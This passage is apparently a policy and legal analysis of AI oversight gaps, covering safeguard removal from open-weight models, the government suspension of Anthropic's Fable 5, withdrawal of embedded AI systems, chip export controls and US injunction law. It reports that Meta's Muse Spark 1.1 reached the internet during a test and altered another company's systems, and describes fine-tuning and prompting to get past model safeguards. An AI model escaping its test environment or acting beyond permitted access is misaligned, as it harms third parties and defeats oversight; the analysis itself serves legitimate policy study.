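Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. It is unclear from this account whether the answer was correct, which matters more than whether the model refused.

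Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive retraining. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has nothing to recover and must teach the model from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, then tried to teach the dangerous material to that model and to models whose defenses were added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant. The institute found no significant loss of performance. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

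Filtering has some serious limits. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper. An attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but developers rarely publish enough about their filtering for outsiders to compare methods. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for niche topics or for general behavior such as refusing harmful requests.

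It may also work poorly for hacking, because finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. This would matter because the classified tests in the White House's voluntary review are about hacking.

Developers can also alter a finished model so that harmful retraining takes longer. The designers of these methods often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the models, the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The Singapore document still gave the same figure in August 2026. Methods that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

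Even the better results may mean little in practice. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of training steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they do not know whether the need for suitable training data would slow an attacker down. An attacker also has to succeed only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove them and upload the result for everyone else.

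An open model should therefore be judged by how dangerous its worst modified version could be. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, which makes tests of the intact version more misleading for those models. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful uses. Z.AI took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 and let vetted security partners examine the model before it published the weights.

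### Whether the US gap let dangerous models out

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and developers have published far more capable open models since. Even if the order had stayed in force, it could not have blocked any of the releases below, because it required reports, not approval. On published weights, it ordered only a study, which NTIA carried out.

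| Model | Published | Developer | What the order would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek, China | Nothing |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | August 5, 2025 | OpenAI, United States | Probably nothing, since the training of such small models was probably below the reporting threshold |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Nvidia, United States | A report to the government, if the training was large enough |
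| Inkling | By July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab, United States | A report to the government, if the training was large enough |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | Moonshot AI, China | Nothing |
| GLM-5.3 | September 4, 2026 | Z.AI, China | Nothing |

R1 is the clearest case, because DeepSeek trained it while the order was still in force. The order did not bind Chinese companies training models in China, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Chinese weights were also the basis for most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, which 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarizes.

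The American originals are harder to judge. A report on Nemotron 3 Ultra or Inkling might have alarmed an official, who could have tried to stop publication with some other power, as the government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. There is little sign that either model would have justified this. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Anyone who wanted an open model for a harmful purpose could use the more capable Chinese one.

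An incident at Meta is a better argument for the old reports. During a cybersecurity test, its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, 2026, almost four weeks after opening the model to outside developers. It was planning to publish the weights of the next version. If the training was large enough, Order 14110 would have required Meta to give the government its safety test results, and officials might then have asked questions before the next version's weights were published.

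A president who kept Order 14110 might have built stricter rules on top of it, but nobody can test this. The US came closest to a real restriction in July 2026, when the administration that had revoked the order was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", and the government did not impose the ban. A ban would have limited only what Americans could do with K3, because Moonshot would still have published it from Beijing.

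The evidence up to December 2026 does not support the claim that the gap in American oversight allowed the release of dangerous models. That claim would be much stronger if an American developer published a model that was trained above the old reporting threshold and was clearly more capable than any other open model.

### What limits the harm

The harm a release does depends partly on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. K3 finished just behind the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, and ahead of the month-old open model GLM-5.2, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. K3 added no new ability compared with the closed models, but their developers can monitor and close users' accounts, so K3's release mainly increased what people could do unsupervised.

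This comparison can also make an unsafe release seem justified. NTIA, which used it, warned that releasing another unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases. Each open model can then look acceptable next to the last one while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator could avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as what was available two years earlier, as well as with the latest release.

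Hardware is a stronger limit for the largest models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, that model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes. Storing K3's weights alone would take about twenty such chips. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Hugging Face's summer figures are consistent with this. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

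People who lack the hardware to run a large model can rent it from a cloud company, which can cut off their access. A distilled version has part of the large model's ability and runs on an ordinary computer, so nobody can cut off access once someone has downloaded it. Hardware therefore limits people less as developers make small models more capable.

Newer models also overtake old ones quickly. Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor by November 5, 2026, just over three months after K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Once a better open model exists, people have less reason to misuse the old one. This reduces the harm from K3 itself but moves the risk to its successor. Newer models make people safer only if defenders improve as well, for instance by using them to find and fix the security flaws that an old model could exploit.

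Old models also stay in use for a long time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still had about 7.4 million downloads a month in the spring of 2026, about nine months after its release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who withdraws a harmful model should replace it with a safer version, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. That should work for most users, who want the best model available, but not for someone who chose the old model because of the harm it could do.

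## How far hosted models, built-in AI systems and exported chips can be withdrawn

Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within about five hours of receiving a government order. This was the fullest test so far of withdrawing a hosted model, though an easy one, because the model had been public for only three days. Organizations take much longer to remove AI systems they have used for months, and a seller may never recover an exported chip.

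### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials did not object, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

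On Thursday evening, Amazon gave administration officials a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor and kept them running. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., so customers had a few hours' warning at most.

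In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, according to Steptoe. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Withdrawing a model from some people can therefore be harder than withdrawing it from all of them, though a company that already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

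Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and the two sides have since given different accounts. White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

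The technical case for the order looks weak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own much less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report described. If they are right, the order removed very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

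Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 followed on July 1. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

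- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained the classifier and says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic could add the classifier for every user at once.

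Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but it did so only after they issued a legal order. The order took little effort to issue because such letters, Kessler told Congress, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. These methods depend on the developer being within reach of American law.

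### What the suspension cost

The harm to customers is hard to quantify. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The model was three days old, so few of them can have come to rely on it, and Carns was probably describing early trials. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, filled the gap.

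The loss of trust may last longer than the interruption. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again and that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

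The suspension also left in place whatever people had already made with the models. During early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase. The model took a day, and Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months, according to Anthropic. Software teams keep old versions of their code, so Stripe could probably have reversed the change easily on the first day. Reversing it would have become harder each week as engineers built on it.

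Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Data from June 9 would have lasted until July 9, so while the model was off, the company could still search the whole period of public use for misuse.

Some effects of the suspension outlasted it. Cosmic, which sells website software, tells customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any automated work rerouted to the older Opus 4.8 model will stay there unless they switch it back, and some customers will surely never do so.

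### How an AI system becomes embedded

Companies usually connect a hosted model to their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In principle, they can change suppliers by changing the model's name in their code, but they first have to find every place where the name appears. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to search their sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems. Some integrations adopt the newest model automatically, so a business could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to.

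A replacement model also behaves differently. Staff write instructions to suit one model, and another may follow them less well or refuse them. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, told clients to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in quality or safety behavior. It also warned that going back to an earlier model from the same supplier is rarely enough for critical work. Gartner sells advice on this kind of problem and may overstate it, but the warning fits how people build these systems, because they test with one model and have little reason to test with a second.

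Contracts and certification further slow the switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers, data restrictions and validation procedures before rerouting work. A bank that had to validate an AI system before using it to assess loans might have to validate its replacement too. Rules that make companies careful about adopting AI can therefore also slow its removal.

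Staff are probably the hardest thing to restore when an organization withdraws an AI system. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The union objected that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologized and reversed the cuts. It could do this because only weeks had passed. After a year, many of those workers would have had other jobs, and the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements. An organization that keeps its staff but moves them to other work loses the old skills more slowly.

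Good figures on the cost of changing AI suppliers are scarce. The closest evidence is a survey by the investment firm a16z, which found that 81% of enterprises use at least three families of AI models in 2026, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. This suggests that most large companies already have contracts with more than one supplier, which removes one source of delay. But a company that uses each model for a different job, such as writing code or answering customers, may have no replacement ready if it loses one.

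### Replacing Claude in the US government

The US government's replacement of Claude is the best case for measuring how long removal takes. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump gave agencies that had built Claude into their work, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop using it. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is challenging in court.

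Claude was by then part of Maven, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and suggesting targets. Palantir had built several of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the department's leaders were alarmed to learn how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative, according to Fortune (2026).

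The Pentagon had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes many months. Staff had learned to watch for Claude's mistakes and had to adjust to a new model, since each model makes its own kinds of mistakes.

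On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier, and Michael expected to finish by the end of September. The withdrawal would then have taken about seven months, slightly longer than Trump had allowed. The Air Force's research laboratory had told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by September 1 (TechNews, 2026, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*).

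Michael says that the change has gone very well and that Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT models to Claude. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and so had a motive to say this, but new models improve quickly enough that the claim is plausible. On the Pentagon's separate AI portal, which staff use for unclassified work, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini only on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

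Seven months is fast for the Pentagon, and the conditions were unusually good. The president had given a direct order, and several rivals wanted the work. The Pentagon was also replacing one AI model with another, so it could keep everything around the model. If a restored rule had banned AI from the task, the Pentagon would have had to rebuild the process people had used before.

The old system also kept running in the meantime. McNamee reported that in early March, days after Trump's order, Claude was still helping Maven rank targets in the US campaign in Iran. If officials thought the supplier was a danger, they accepted that danger during a war because they had no replacement ready. Similarly, after a gap in oversight, a rule that returns in January but allows seven months for compliance would leave the systems it forbids in use until August.

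### When users want the old model back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner and compared losing it to losing a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have it back, and he later admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI was technically able to withdraw GPT-4o at any time, but customers' objections led it to reverse the decision.

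The company tried again more slowly. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did so despite protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which was probably still several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Nearly everyone else had switched without being forced to during the six months when they could choose between models.

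A regulator would face the same problem with less flexibility. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back to calm its customers, but a government that restores a rule has to enforce it against a product that people have become attached to. The longer the gap in oversight, the more people will have become attached. Keeping GPT-4o available alongside the new model for a while solved most of OpenAI's problem, and this had little downside because nobody had an urgent safety reason to switch GPT-4o off.

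### Chips that have already left

After the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, sellers could send advanced chips to countries such as Poland and Switzerland without the limits the rule would have set. Exports to the Gulf states still needed licenses under older controls. In November 2025 the government allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Before then, it would normally have refused them.

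The seller has little control over a chip once the buyer has it. Nvidia's security chief wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could find and use any built-in way to shut a chip down. Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about possible hidden controls in its H20 chips. Nvidia can stop supplying repairs and software updates, which would inconvenience buyers, but a working chip will keep running without them. Large cloud companies plan to use theirs for about five or six years.

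Control over exported chips depends heavily on who runs them. Microsoft also received licenses in 2025 to send chips to its own data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The US government could order Microsoft to switch those chips off, much as it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, though the Emirates could try to seize the buildings. The US government's only leverage over chips that belong to G42 is the threat to withhold future supplies.

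Several proposals would make sellers check where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Suppose a company buys chips for a data center in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away. The reply should take a few milliseconds. If smugglers moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, because no signal can travel faster than light. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip, or at least its key, is nearby.

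In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing software of this kind for customers to install if they chose. Because it is software, it can work on some chips that already left the factory. But a smuggler would not install it unless the law or the seller required it.

Location checks would help against smuggling but do very little about chips sold lawfully during a gap in oversight. If a company sold a chip to Poland during the gap, the check would only confirm that the chip is in Poland. Reversing the sale would require a chip that can be disabled remotely, or one that stops working unless its owner regularly renews a permit. Manufacturers would have to build in either feature before the sale, and many foreign customers would refuse to buy such chips while they had an alternative.

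### When each deployment becomes hard to undo

In order, from the earliest point to the latest:

1. **Published weights** become impossible to withdraw when the first person outside the developer's control finishes downloading them, often within hours.
2. **Exported chips** become hard to recover on delivery to a foreign owner, usually weeks or months after the sale. Until then the government can stop the shipment. If an American company runs the chips abroad, the government can still have them switched off later.
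3. **Built-in systems** become hard to remove when the organization gives up its old way of working, for instance by closing the previous system or letting its staff go. This may take months or years, and replacing the AI with a similar product remains possible throughout.
4. **Hosted models** never become technically hard for their developer to switch off, but the cost to users grows as they come to depend on the model.

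## How courts decide whether a harm is irreparable

Anyone who asks an American court to step in before trial usually has to prove that they will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case ends, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not repair. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, but a judge would not necessarily find that publishing them causes this kind of harm, so someone can be right that a release is irreversible and still have their request denied.

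### The four-part test

The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a case about whales and dolphins. The Navy was training sailors to find submarines with sonar off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. Environmental groups argued that it should first have prepared a full study of the environmental effects, and lower courts restricted the training. The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. It held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

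1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors the plaintiff.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, which the justices called too lenient. But they ruled for the Navy because, even if the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, the need for realistic training outweighed it. If someone had asked a judge in March 2026 to switch off Claude while it was helping the military rank targets in Iran, the government would surely have made the same argument.

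One passage in *Winter* may help people who challenge a new technology. The justices thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in the same waters for 40 years, and so was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A developer could not point to such a record for a model far more capable than any before it. But the passage concerned a statute that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, and no similar federal statute covers private companies' AI models.

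The test for a stay is nearly the same. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man asked a court to postpone his deportation while it reviewed his case. The Supreme Court held that judges should consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing of likely success, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent.

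A court that stays the rescission of a safety rule keeps the old rule in force. It does not have to order anyone to regulate, because a stay, unlike an injunction, does not direct anyone's conduct.

*Nken* also shows that a change in the law can make a harm reparable. Before 1996, American courts lost the power to review a deportation once the person had left the country. Congress then let people continue their cases from abroad, and the justices concluded that deportation alone was not irreparable because someone who won could return and regain their former status. In 2012, the government's lawyers wrote to the Court that they were not confident this process had worked as consistently as their brief had implied. If a company says it could remove its AI system from a hospital, a judge might reasonably ask whether it has ever done so.

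It is hard to predict how the Supreme Court will apply the test in urgent cases. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the justices rarely give reasons when they grant or refuse emergency stays.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Much of the detail comes from *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many lawsuits against federal agencies. Pipeline companies asked the court to suspend an order that ended contract terms requiring their customers to pay for a minimum amount of gas. They feared that customers would buy less, leaving the pipelines to pay their own suppliers for gas they could not sell. The judges refused and called the requests an abuse of the judicial process, partly because no company had produced evidence that even one supplier planned to stop dealing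 with it.

The court required an injury that is "both certain and great", and imminent. A plaintiff must prove either that the harm has happened before and is likely to happen again, or that it is certain to happen in the near future. The challenged action must also directly cause the harm. "Certain" is a stricter standard than the "likely" in *Winter*, but judges in Washington still cite both cases.

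This standard is hard to meet for anyone who fears harm from a new AI model. Suppose a hospital argues, before a model's weights are published, that criminals will use them to attack its computers. No such attack has happened yet, so the hospital would have to show that one is likely soon and that the attacker would not have managed just as well with an older model. Developers often argue that a release adds little risk beyond what existing models already pose, and in court they can use the same point to argue that the release would not cause the harm.

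The rule about money is probably easier to satisfy. Under *Wisconsin Gas*, a financial loss that the plaintiff could later recover does not count, however large, unless it threatens to destroy the plaintiff's business. Lichtman's *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) distinguishes three reasons why a later payment may not be enough: no payment could replace what the victim lost, such as years spent in prison; the person responsible cannot pay; or, most often, the court cannot reliably put a figure on the loss. Harm from published weights could qualify on any of these grounds. An attack might kill people, the attacker might be unknown or unable to pay, and it is hard to put a price on thousands of fake images of someone's face.

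The harm must also arrive before the court can decide the case. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Sonderling* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, objected to the start date of a new rule on its financial reports. It expected to have to correct its records by hand, probably in July 2027. Chief Judge James Boasberg expected to rule well before then, so he saw no need for an emergency order. A planned release of model weights would pass this test, because the harm could begin the same day. But a plaintiff who learns of the release only when the weights appear on Hugging Face is too late to stop it.

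Plaintiffs can also lose because they waited. In 2025 federal agencies took down several public websites that mapped pollution and other environmental burdens. The Sierra Club and other groups waited several months before asking a judge to restore them, partly because they hoped the agencies would change their minds. The judge held the delay against them, according to a case summary by midpage (2025), a legal research service. A group that opposes the repeal of an AI rule would face the same problem. It would have little evidence of harm at first, but if it spent six months gathering more, the judge might decide that the matter was never urgent.

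Some appeals courts let a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weaker one on another. The most important for AI is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters. In *United Farm Workers v. United States Department of Labor* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California summarizes the Ninth Circuit's approach, known as the sliding scale. A plaintiff who would suffer much more than the defendant need only raise "serious questions" about whether the conduct is legal, rather than show that it will probably win, but must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

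The scale therefore helps plaintiffs who have an uncertain legal argument and a near-certain injury, but not those who have an excellent legal argument and an uncertain injury. Most people who worry about a future AI model are in the second group. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, would have let a very strong legal case make up for a less likely harm.

### A formula for weighing mistakes

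Judge Richard Posner put the problem into algebra in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and the distributor wanted its contract back until trial. Posner reasoned that a judge who decides early, on incomplete evidence, may well be wrong, and should choose the course on which mistakes are likely to cost less. The judge should grant the injunction if

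P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses relief, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose P is 40%, Hp is 100 and Hd is 50. The expected harm is 40 (0.4 × 100) if the judge refuses the injunction and 30 (0.6 × 50) if the judge grants it, so the judge should grant it.

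Only harm that nobody can repair counts, so the answer can change if one side could later repay the other. All the examples below use a 40% chance.

| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of granting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side could repay the other's loss | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | Grant |
| The defendant could repay 80 of the plaintiff's 100 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | Refuse |
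| The same, but the plaintiff has also put up a bond that would repay 40 of the defendant's 50 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Grant |
| The plaintiff faces a 1% chance of losing 10,000, which nobody could repay | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | Grant |

In the first example, the answer changes once the defendant can repay a quarter of the plaintiff's loss. The real defendant, the stapler maker, was insolvent and could probably have repaid very little. The distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, and if the maker went bankrupt, the distributor would have to compete with other creditors for repayment. Posner therefore treated the loss as irreparable. The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to cover the maker's losses if the injunction turned out to be a mistake, and the court upheld the injunction.

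The last row is the most relevant to advanced AI. Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 weighs as much as a certain loss of 100. Under *Winter* the plaintiff would fail at once, because a harm with a 1% chance is not likely. The ordinary test therefore excludes some of the risks that worry AI researchers most, such as a small chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic. Courts have good reason to exclude them, because anyone can allege a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and a judge with a few weeks and two opposing experts cannot reliably tell 1% from 0.001%. At 0.001%, the expected harm of refusing an injunction would fall from 40 to 0.04.

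The formula also favors plaintiffs who will probably lose, like the one in the first row, while *Winter* requires plaintiffs to show that they are likely to win. Posner wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and only summarized what judges already did. But in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, his colleague Judge Will called the method novel and "intellectually diverting", and said the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards.

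Posner would add harm to third parties to either side of the formula, which would matter a lot in a case about AI because most of the people at risk from a release won't be parties to the case. The judge in the Sierra Club case counted only the harm to the groups that sued, not the public's loss of the websites. Under the four-part test, judges can weigh harm to the public when they consider the public interest, but only after the plaintiff has proved an irreparable harm of their own.

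Lichtman argues that the formula should also count the lasting, undeserved gains that a wrong decision can give one side. Suppose a group sues over the repeal of a testing rule, the judge refuses to suspend the repeal, and a developer uses the time to win customers who never leave. In the second row, the expected harm from refusing is only 8. If the developer's lasting gain is worth 60, adding it raises the expected total to 0.4 × (20 + 60) = 32. That is more than the 30 for suspending the repeal, so the judge should suspend it.

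This remains an academic proposal, but it fits gaps in oversight well. A developer that expects to keep its gains has a reason to release during the gap and to drag out the lawsuit. The main difficulty is that customers also gain, because they get a product they want. Lichtman discusses the objection that such gains are welcome windfalls, but thinks a gain that the final judgment would have denied is still an error.

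### Stays under section 705, and who they protect

Anyone who challenges the repeal of an agency's AI rule would probably ask for a stay under section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act (U.S. Code, 2011). Under that section, an agency may postpone its own action during a lawsuit when it "finds that justice so requires". A court may postpone an agency's action, or "preserve status or rights", as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Judges generally apply the same four-part test to these stays as to preliminary injunctions.

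If a company sues over a rule that a new administration dislikes, the agency itself can try to postpone the rule while the case continues, which can open a gap in oversight.

When a court suspends a repeal, the status quo is the situation before the repeal, with the rule in force. Suppose an agency repeals a rule on pre-release model testing, effective March 1. A stay on February 20 would prevent any gap, but a stay on April 1 would restore the rule while leaving public any weights that developers published in March. The government may also argue that a court cannot postpone something that has already happened. In the farmworkers' case, it argued that part of the request was moot because the rule had been in effect for more than three months.

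Section 705 covers only agencies. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so nobody could have used a section 705 stay to suspend President Trump's revocation of Order 14110.

The Supreme Court ruled against universal injunctions in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), which arose from three lawsuits against the president's order restricting birthright citizenship. The vote was six to three, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Calls Universal Injunctions Into Doubt* (2025).

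Sohoni (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, lists the routes to broad relief that the ruling left open, including class actions, lawsuits by associations or states, and orders under the Administrative Procedure Act. The last route is uncertain because, as the law firm McGuireWoods points out, the majority did not decide whether courts can annul a rule for everyone under that act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thinks they can, and that they can also suspend a rule for everyone before the case ends. Justices Clarence Thomas, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett have expressed doubts about annulling rules for everyone. According to Just Security, there may be five votes to keep that power.

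Relief limited to the parties works well enough for a company that wants to escape a rule, but it makes little sense against a release of model weights, because a court cannot protect one hospital from a model that everyone else can download. Barrett's majority opinion in *CASA* accepted that some orders cannot help the plaintiff without helping other people. Its example was a person who sues a neighbor for playing loud music, where the only workable order also makes the street quieter for everyone else. A plaintiff who proved irreparable harm from a particular release could therefore argue for stopping the release altogether, even after *CASA*.

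### Compliance costs against future harms

Companies that want to suspend a rule can often prove irreparable harm more easily than people who want to keep one, because people generally cannot sue the government for money without its consent, a doctrine called sovereign immunity. A company that spends $5 million to comply with a federal rule will not get the money back if a court later annuls the rule. An ordinary expense can therefore count as irreparable when the defendant is a federal agency, though it would not in a lawsuit between two businesses.

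Suppose the government required developers to submit open-weight models for testing 30 days before release. A developer could prove the rule harmed it with a budget showing its compliance costs. If the government later repealed the rule, a group seeking to restore it would have to predict which model a developer would publish, who would misuse it and how this would injure the group. The repeal might do far more harm than the rule, but the rule's costs are much easier to prove.

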